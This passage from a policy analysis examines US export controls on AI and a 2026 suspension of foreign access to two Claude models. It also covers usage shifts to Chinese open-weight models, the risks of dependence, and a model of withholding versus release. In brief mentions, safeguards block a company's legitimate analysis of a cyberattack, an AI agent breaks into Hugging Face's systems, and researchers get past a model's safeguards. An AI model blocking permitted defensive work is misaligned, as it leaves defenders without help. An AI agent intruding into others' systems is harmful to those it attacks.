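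Slower releases could increase the average capability lag, because the lag grows until a better open model appears. If Moonshot were the only lab releasing models, and each was two months behind at release, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, the average lag would be five months with a release every six months and eight months with one every year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a gap of up to nine months. Releases from other Chinese labs would shorten the wait for a better model, but less compute could leave each new model further behind at release.

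The rule may give Chinese labs more reason to publish weights, because they will have fewer overseas computers for serving foreign customers. But the rule also makes it harder for them to train models worth downloading. If the second effect is larger, tighter chip controls will make Chinese open models less appealing abroad, contrary to the backfire argument.

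## What happened when the US suspended foreign access to two Claude models

For 18 days starting in June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to have a license to let any foreigner use Claude Fable 5, its strongest model on general sale, or Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The suspension affected foreign users directly, whereas chip controls affect them only through the models that Chinese labs manage to build. It is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether people who lose access to an American model switch to a Chinese one.

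### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted organizations that use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off access to two Claude models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers kept access to its other models, according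 to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

On June 26, the department eased the order, allowing Anthropic to share Mythos 5 with a list of approved organizations and with its own foreign employees (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). The US lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter, which also catches some harmless coding requests and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

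The order cited national security but gave no details. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, the order did little to hinder foreign attackers, who could get the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

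### How using a model became an export

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for some activity. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, this letter's breadth was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

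The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States because, Cyber Security News reports, it covered deemed exports as well as ordinary ones. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in the next office, US law deems this an export to France. The letter relied on a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a license when a product might end up with a foreign military's intelligence service.

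It is unclear whether the rule fits a model that people use over the internet, since customers receive the model's answers but never its weights. A writer in the Harvard Law Review accepts that Anthropic releases each answer to the user, but points out that the letter restricted the models and did not mention answers. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, has said that potential access alone is not a release. *Sovereign by necessity?* adds that the United States had not generally treated foreigners' remote use of its software services as an export (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Law professor Alan Rozenshtein nonetheless found the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

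The government may not have meant to target foreigners. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials wanted to stop an unsafe release and that export control was the only legal tool available. The head of BIS later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Neither point would do much to reassure a foreign customer, because a single department had switched off a commercial product worldwide in one evening.

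### GLM-5.2 and the first reactions

Z.ai launched its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the order. According to BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Banned While GLM‑5.2 Opens to All Users*, subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan got the model first, and Z.ai promised the API and the weights for the following week. The API opened on June 16, and the weights followed by June 17 under a standard permissive license with no regional restrictions.

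*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the launch as a response to the order. Z.ai may have moved up the date, and it certainly adjusted its marketing, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes too long to train for the order to have prompted its development. The company wrote that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% in Hong Kong on Monday, June 15, but the jump is a poor measure of what the order was worth to the company. The shares had already gained more than 800% since January, and investors were reacting to a strong new model as well as to a rival's trouble.

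Governments and companies in allied countries reacted quickly but in different ways. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean startup Upstage, said his country should become "as self-reliant as we can". Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defense, which would replace one US supplier with another. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected companies and governments to explore models from Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada as well as Chinese open models.

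Some sellers used the suspension to advertise. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, a US defense contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so they would control their own systems. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser also count this as a response, though the city, like Z.ai, must have started work well before June 12.

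Of these reactions, only Rio's involved a product built on a Chinese model. The others show that buyers wanted a supplier the US government could not cut off, but most did not name China as their choice.

### Weekly shares on OpenRouter

The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) uses OpenRouter data to calculate each developer's share of input tokens during June. Fable 5 was available for only the first few days of the week of June 9.

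| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

GLM-5.2 seems mainly to have replaced other Chinese models, although the blog post concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. From the first week to the last, Z.ai gained 6.7 percentage points, while the other four Chinese developers lost a total of 7.7. Google, which was under no order, lost 3.2 points over the same period, more than twice as many as Anthropic.

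Anthropic's token count leads to a similar conclusion. It fell from 5.95 trillion in the week of Fable 5's release to 5.63 trillion two weeks later, a drop of 0.32 trillion. GLM-5.2 handled about 2.1 trillion tokens in that later week. Even if all of Anthropic's lost tokens had gone to GLM-5.2, they would make up only 15% of its use. If Anthropic had kept its peak share of 20.7%, it would have handled about 1 trillion more tokens that week, still less than half of GLM-5.2's total.

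The daily figures help separate the shutdown from the launch. Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, normally handled about 63 billion tokens a day.

| Date | GLM-5.1 (billion tokens) | GLM-5.2 (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, June 13 | 42 | 0 |
| Sunday, June 14 | 36 | 0 |
| Monday, June 15 | 50 | 0 |
| Tuesday, June 16 | 232 | 30 |
| Wednesday, June 17 | 346 | 255 |
| Friday, June 19 | 67 | 265 |

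For three days, Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 had not yet reached OpenRouter. Z.ai's traffic stayed below its usual level on all three days and rose only after GLM-5.2 arrived. Two of those days fell on a weekend, and GLM-5.1 was too weak to replace Fable 5, so some users may have looked for a substitute without finding one at Z.ai. Surprisingly, much of the first surge went to GLM-5.1, perhaps because coding tools fell back on it automatically or developers tried both versions.

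These shares have two flaws. The Z.ai row seems to leave out GLM-5.1, which had nearly 2% of the tokens in the first week, so Z.ai did not start from zero. The blog post also counts only 29 trillion tokens in the week of June 9, whereas OpenRouter's own total for the week ending June 15 was 47.1 trillion, according to Digital Today, so the analysis probably misses many less popular models. The developers in the table account for nearly all the counted tokens in the first week but only 95% in the last, and the other 5% may include Chinese companies such as Moonshot. Even if all of that 5% were Chinese, the Chinese share would have risen by less than four points during June, a small change compared with its rise since late 2024.

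### Vercel's gateway

Vercel, a US company that hosts web applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway and publishes monthly reports on its use. The combined share of tokens going to four Chinese open-weight labs (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). It reached 36% in July, according to *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026). The share grew by an average of nine points a month from April to June and by seven points in July.

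Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models had 28.4% of the gateway's tokens on June 24, in the middle of the suspension. That was about the same as the average for the whole month. Their share grew fastest while customers could use Fable 5 freely, reaching a record 62% on August 22, more than seven weeks after the model returned.

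Most of the growth up to June came from DeepSeek, whose share of tokens rose from less than 1% in April to 22.6% in June. Much of its later growth came from taking share from Google in consumer products such as personal assistants. Vercel thinks DeepSeek and Anthropic's Opus models never competed, because customers first decide how good a model a task needs and then choose by price among the models that qualify.

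GLM-5.2 is a more plausible substitute for Claude because Z.ai built it for long coding and agent tasks. It ranked eleventh on the gateway by the last week of June. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model of the same kind, came out on July 16 and ranked eighth by the end of that month, although nothing was suspended in July. GLM-5.2 could therefore have started as quickly without the suspension order.

Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, then returned to 65% in July. A drop of that size is plausible because Anthropic's most expensive model was unavailable for more than half of June. But the share was also about 61% in April, when there was no suspension, so the drop may be normal variation.

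### Why these figures cannot isolate the order's effect

A good test would compare people who lost the models with similar people who kept them. Nobody kept them after Anthropic's shutdown, since American developers lost Fable 5 at the same time as French ones. OpenRouter's and Vercel's published June figures also combine customers from all countries, so they do not show whether foreign customers behaved differently.

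The effect of the suspension is hard to isolate because too many other things changed at once. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 was the highest-ranked open-weight model in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. It would have attracted users even without the suspension. At about the same time, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied. Customers looking to replace Fable 5 therefore had fewer new American models to choose from, which, if anything, should have made Chinese models more attractive than a restriction on Anthropic alone would have.

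Price also favored Chinese models. Gordon reports that a million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5 and $3.48 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Digital Today links the widening gap between US and Chinese models on OpenRouter to several US companies' move away from flat-rate subscriptions in this period. At a sixth of GPT-5.5's price per token, GLM-5.2 would still cost about 44% as much per task, because it used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

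The suspension was also a mild test of how access restrictions affect adoption abroad. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers had come to depend on it. In its first four days on Vercel's gateway, it received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Opus stayed available throughout, so most users could return to the Claude model they had used the week before. A long suspension of every Claude model would have given them a much stronger reason to leave Claude.

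### Lost use and lost trust

The order could have led users to switch models in two ways. They might have used another model while Fable 5 was unavailable and gone back when it returned. Or they might have stopped relying on American models because they feared the US government would suspend access again. Only this loss of trust would produce a lasting shift, and it might not show up in June.

Fable 5 certainly lost some use, because nobody could send it a request for almost three weeks. The OpenRouter figures suggest that most of this work either stayed with Anthropic or went to several other companies. Anthropic's share in the last week of June was only 1.5 percentage points below its share before Fable 5 came out. In July, Fable 5's daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level.

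The same July report contains the best candidate for evidence of lost trust. Vercel found that nine in ten teams using Fable 5 that month had not used it before the suspension. This figure mostly reflects how few teams had used the model before then, and it doesn't show that they left. If 100 teams had tried the model in its first days, and all of them had come back in July along with 900 new ones, nine in ten would have been new even though nobody had left.

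The volume is more informative, because if every original team had returned and used the model as much as before, the newcomers' requests should have pushed the total above its earlier level. Some of the original teams must therefore have used Fable 5 less or stopped. They may have lost confidence in it, or they may have used it less because the new filter blocked more harmless coding requests. Their use might also have fallen anyway, since teams often test a new model heavily for a few days before deciding how much to use it.

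Businesses in the United States kept buying from Anthropic. According to *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) by Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, 42.4% of businesses paid for Anthropic's products in June, up 1.4 points from May. The share rose to 43.5% in July and 43.8% in August. In June, 5.8% of AI-using businesses used platforms that offer open and Chinese models, and 93.2% of those businesses also paid Anthropic. Fable 5 sold slowly, making up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month back. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* attributes this to price, since Fable 5 cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

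Ramp's customers are American, so the figures cannot show whether foreign companies or governments have changed their plans. Claims about foreign customers rest mostly on opinion. On July 1, the day Fable 5 returned, Graylin and Rosenwasser predicted that the loss of trust would be difficult to repair. *Mythos danger false alarm*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, asserts that European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers.

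Online discussion offers some evidence of distrust, though much of it had little to do with foreign access. *Quantitative Analysis* tracked posts on Hacker News and Reddit, two sites popular with programmers. Anger at the government peaked on June 12 and then faded, while criticism of Anthropic grew and was the stronger of the two by July 2. The complaints were partly about the terms of Fable 5's return, especially the filter and a limit on how much of a subscription customers could use on the model.

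Lost trust is likely to affect adoption slowly. A company that has built its products around Claude needs time to test and adopt a replacement, and may begin by sending only some of its work elsewhere. The analyst Poe Zhao expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement". Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order to US control of satellite navigation. Although Europe and the US had been allies for decades, the possibility that Washington might deny the GPS signal in a crisis led Europe to build its own system, Galileo. Flat usage figures in June and July are therefore weak evidence of where governments will buy their AI in five years.

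The shutdown of US accounts could still help researchers distinguish the effect of losing access from the effect of fearing another order. American and foreign customers lost the same models for the same days, but the government's order covered only foreigners. If foreign customers moved away from Claude faster than Americans after July 1, fear of another order would be a more plausible explanation for the difference than lost access. OpenRouter already sorts its customers by billing address, so it could make this comparison.

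## Whether wide use becomes lasting influence

A developer who uses Qwen this year can use something else next year. Wide use gives China lasting influence only if its models become hard to leave, or if they shape what people build and read while using them. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, considers today's dependence shallow, because a ministry that can retrain a US model next quarter has not committed to Chinese models. Dependence could deepen if tools, trained engineers and derived models accumulate around Chinese models faster than users can move them to alternatives.

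### Four routes from use to influence

The most ordinary way for wide use to become lasting influence is through habit. A company that fine-tunes Qwen writes prompts and tests for it and hires people who know it, so the next project is cheaper with Qwen than with a rival model. Huawei has promised technical training to 300,000 Pakistanis and 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. But US companies run similar programs, as Sharma notes, and much of what an engineer learns from running one open model applies to any other.

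Hardware could create a stronger tie, because replacing a data center costs far more than replacing a file. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. When it released its next major model in spring 2026, chips from eight Chinese companies could run it on the first day. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Alibaba and Huawei systems could also run Kimi K3 by the time its weights came out. If popular models come to run best on Chinese chips, foreign users will have a reason to buy those chips. For now, though, engineers can move a Chinese model to US chips in days, and China's own labs are short of the chips that the country might otherwise export.

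Technical standards gave China influence in telecoms. Chinese companies hold a leading share of the patents declared essential to 5G, which makers of 5G equipment need to use. Open models have no close equivalent yet. The Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting models to outside tools, came from Anthropic, a US company.

A model's values and omissions can matter even if users are free to switch to another model. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. A school that builds a tutor on such a model may pass the model's omissions on to students, even if it runs the model on its own computers. The school could retrain the model, but it would first have to notice what was missing. Download counts cannot show whether such omissions change what anyone believes.

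### The comparison with Huawei

US officials and analysts often compare Chinese open models to Huawei's telecom equipment. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department staffer, warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which developing countries rely on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems.

Sharma describes how dependence developed in telecoms. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded enormous contracts without competition, and it lost so much bargaining power that it split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei. Removing Chinese equipment is also expensive. The US Congress first provided $1.9 billion to take it out of rural American networks, then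 had to add $3 billion when approved costs reached $4.98 billion, and six years later the work is still unfinished.

Model weights are much easier to replace than base stations. A downloaded copy of Kimi K3 keeps working if Moonshot closes or Beijing objects, and its owner can copy it or move it to other chips. The owner can replace it by downloading, adapting and testing another model. Sharma accepts that the comparison with base stations fails for the weights but thinks it holds for the chips, clouds, loans and training around them. In 2025, for example, Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day under US pressure, so the case shows Washington's leverage at least as clearly as Beijing's.

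The largest models are harder to run independently. Because Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, many users will rent computers and depend on the owners, who are often American. African national AI projects, for instance, rely heavily on US clouds and grants. Moonshot keeps some control through K3's license, which requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. The license gives Moonshot a claim on hosting revenue, but Moonshot can't switch off a copy that a ministry has already downloaded.

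### Switching costs and two market shocks

The difficulty of switching AI providers currently protects US companies more than Chinese ones, because it comes mostly from the services around a model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists saved conversations, permissions for coding agents, links to other software and tests tuned to one model's behavior. Publishing weights transfers none of these. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, at an average price of $1.86 per million. Open models cost $0.23 per million and reached about 90% of closed models' performance. Some customers were paying more to avoid switching, but others probably needed the better performance.

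That advantage did not hold for new work, most of which went to open models during 2026. Some established customers also left. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. A company that switches to DeepSeek to save money could also leave it for a cheaper model.

Stock prices roughly reflect what investors expected users to do. Taboga compares price changes around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3.

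| | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No data | −35.1% |

R1's low reported costs made investors doubt future demand for chips. Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, costing $2,437 to run through a standard set of tests, compared with $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In July, shares in other Chinese labs fell the most, especially those of Z.ai, which had owned the top-ranked open model until then. Investors apparently expected Z.ai's users to move to Kimi. Alibaba's shares barely fell, which fits Taboga's argument that companies keep their customers through cloud services and other products more than through model weights.

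Taboga does not treat these changes as effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also reacting to a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. The pattern is better evidence about labs than about countries, because a user who moves from GLM to Kimi still uses a Chinese model.

### Dependence on the next release

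A downloaded model does not get worse, but its owner will want a newer one once competitors have one. Sharma sees this as the closest parallel with Huawei, whose power came from customers having to return to it. Beijing could use this dependence only if it were willing to withhold new models and nobody else offered a good substitute.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The same month, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" in his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Webster warns against reading this as a promise to keep releasing weights. Xi's next point was that AI must remain secure and controllable, and his phrase about open source goes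 back to a 2017 plan that predates large language models.

Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. He doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a clampdown, since the government already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger.

The export controls that China proposed on October 16 cover 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that they exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that officials described the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country. Exporters had to start registering some transfers on October 16, before the rules were final. By October 22, DeepSeek and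 MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that an account linked to state television said AI companies could keep selling as usual.

The draft also exempts use through an API, a website or an app, the kinds of access that a Chinese company or Beijing could most easily cut off later.

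Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, forecasts that China will begin gradual restrictions in late 2028. It expects Beijing to wait for three conditions:

- China's hundreds of AI developers shrink to five to eight large companies, which the government can coordinate. This has begun.
- Foreign developers become so tied to Chinese clouds that they would pay to stay. Takshashila says this condition is "not yet met" and expects it to take another 12 to 18 months.
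- Open models from other countries push down the prices of closed US models without China's help.

Restrictions might then take the form of a six-month delay before weights come out, licenses for the most capable models, or better terms for friendly countries. Takshashila also gives a reason to doubt its own forecast. China dominates the solar panel market but has never restricted exports, because its gains depended on selling the panels. Holding back models too early would likewise send developers to other suppliers.

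China's leverage would depend on how long other suppliers took to catch up. Takshashila thinks a wait of 12 to 18 months would give Beijing real bargaining power. Raschka's figures for early December put the best US open model less than three months behind the best Chinese one, which suggests a shorter wait. The wait could grow if Chinese releases stopped, because US developers of open models would lose both a source of techniques and a competitor.

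### Alliances, exports and national programs

The US government wants other countries to build on American AI. The State Department's Pax Silica initiative aims to create a US-led bloc for AI and chip supply chains, and 35 countries signed its Declaration on AI Opportunity soon after the June order against Anthropic. Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state who announced the signing, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". The European Union disagreed, stressing the importance of digital sovereignty after the order. An Emirati official told Axios it was too early to say how such orders would affect the spread of US technology.

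The US government also wants to export complete packages of chips, cloud services and models. Sharma writes that the programs for doing this are still mostly plans, and that they would leave buyers dependent on closed models, which buyers want to avoid. Nvidia has been more active, because it can sell chips to a government whichever model the government runs.

China has its own bloc, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Takshashila says has 29 countries. Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries. *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that many analysts see the organization as a rival to Pax Silica. Signing on to either requires little of a government, so membership numbers are a poor guide to which models a country will use.

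Other governments are trying to reduce their dependence on the US and China. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that no other country can expect to train frontier models. The US and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Even well-funded programs rely on foreign technology. About 70% of the national projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American.

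Matching an older model is much easier than matching the newest one, because the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After a year, it falls to about 35% of the original amount. A determined government can therefore build a model as good as last year's, but the newest models will keep improving.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper goals. A country can build domestic computing for sensitive work for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt an open model to its own language for less than $10 million. They also advise organizations to use two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open model's weights in reserve, with enough computers to run the model.

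This advice increases demand for Chinese open models, which are among the best available, but reduces the influence China gains from them. An organization that follows it can use Qwen every day and still be ready to switch to another model. Southeast Asia's main regional models already use a mix of US and Chinese base models for this reason.

### The debate over a US ban

Kimi K3 also revived the idea of barring Chinese open models from the United States. After R1 came out, Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to ban AI imports from and exports to China, including open models, according to Just Security. In July 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List and making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese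 companies.

US technology companies objected within days. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, asked the government to base safeguards on a model's capabilities, users and deployment, not on whether its weights were public. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others then argued in a joint statement that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. The statement gained more than 230 signatories.

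OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. *Responsibility follows control*, from dri.es, reports that Dario Amodei later denied that Anthropic supported a ban on open weights and that he called for mandatory safety tests of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The arguments on both sides match commercial interests, since closed labs compete with cheap open models and Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run them.

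Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a ban on Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares such a ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the US market. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* answers the common objection that nobody could enforce a ban by pointing out that most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, all within reach of US law. But it defends a ban only on dangerous models that fail safety tests, not on every Chinese model. Sharma doubts that a general ban on downloads would be lawful and notes that Congress has so far restricted only what government bodies buy and use.

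How much a ban would stop US firms from learning depends on its form. An Entity List designation restricts what Americans can sell to a company, but not their use of weights the company has already published. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and US developers still use its GLM models. Liability for hosting would mainly hurt smaller companies, while a frontier lab could still study Kimi K3 on its own chips. In a survey of founders backed by the startup investor Y Combinator, nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open models, usually through US hosts or on their own machines.

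An import ban like Hawley's would go further. It could end US products built on Kimi and stop US labs from lawfully testing or distilling new Chinese models, though US researchers could still learn methods like GRPO from Chinese papers. Developers elsewhere would keep full access to the models, and Chinese labs could still read US research. The ban would therefore mainly restrict the flow of techniques to the United States.

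A ban could also unsettle allies. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if Washington began deciding which foreign open models its allies may use, it could control their backup as well as the closed models that backup was meant to replace.

### When withholding a model holds back rivals

Commey's model of withholding, whose substitute rates helped explain how restrictions work, compares four policies for a developer that already has a model with both helpful and harmful uses:

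- keep the model behind a controlled service;
- give it to selected defenders first, and publish the weights later;
- publish the weights now, with safeguards;
- publish them now with minimal restrictions.

The people affected are defenders, sophisticated attackers who can look for a substitute, and opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get. Commey assumes that defenders and sophisticated attackers each have a constant chance of finding a substitute, and that they find it independently of each other. Commey also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that sophisticated attackers can remove any safeguards from published weights.

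If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Publishing the model now therefore adds this much to the capability the group can expect to have by then:

gain = q × e^(−λt)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group. In Commey's baseline case, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, attackers gain 0.39*q* from publication after one year and defenders gain 0.50*q*, so withholding the model hurts defenders more. If λ is instead 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, attackers gain 0.82*q* and defenders gain 0.22*q*, so withholding mainly holds back attackers.

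Neither result is enough to decide whether to publish the weights. Opportunistic attackers rarely have a substitute, so publication gives them almost the full *q*. Nobody can recall the weights afterward, which Commey counts as a separate drawback.

Early access for defenders helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which defenders finish this work and τ is the length of their head start, the chance of success is

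μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. With μ at 0.5, λ at 4 and a head start of one year, the chance is only 11%. In the baseline case, μ is 2.5 and the best head start is 1.72 years, which gives a chance of about 72%. Early access is the best policy in that case, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards.

Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them and permanent control in 18.3%. When Commey allowed a wider range of values, the shares were nearly equal, at 33.4% and 32.3%. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

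The same reasoning applies to rivalry between states. Withholding a US model holds back a Chinese lab or agency that has no adequate substitute and cannot soon build, steal or distill one. Advanced hacking was such a case in July 2026. In a joint British and US test on 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. For routine programming, a Chinese lab can use its own model and loses little. Foreign users who cannot afford the hardware to run a large open model lose more.

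Restricting access to AI models can also hinder cyber defenders at home. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards, not a government order, blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. So the company ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines to do the analysis.

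Chip controls work differently because they can slow the training of future substitutes, but they cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model it has already trained. If they delay Chinese releases, everyone abroad who relies on those releases also waits longer.

Two of Commey's assumptions fit this rivalry poorly. The first is that groups find substitutes independently, whereas a release like Kimi K3 gives one to everyone with enough hardware on the same day. The second is that a restriction does not make people search harder for substitutes. If withholding access leads governments to pay for alternatives, as US control of GPS led Europe to build Galileo, the delay from withholding will shrink over time.
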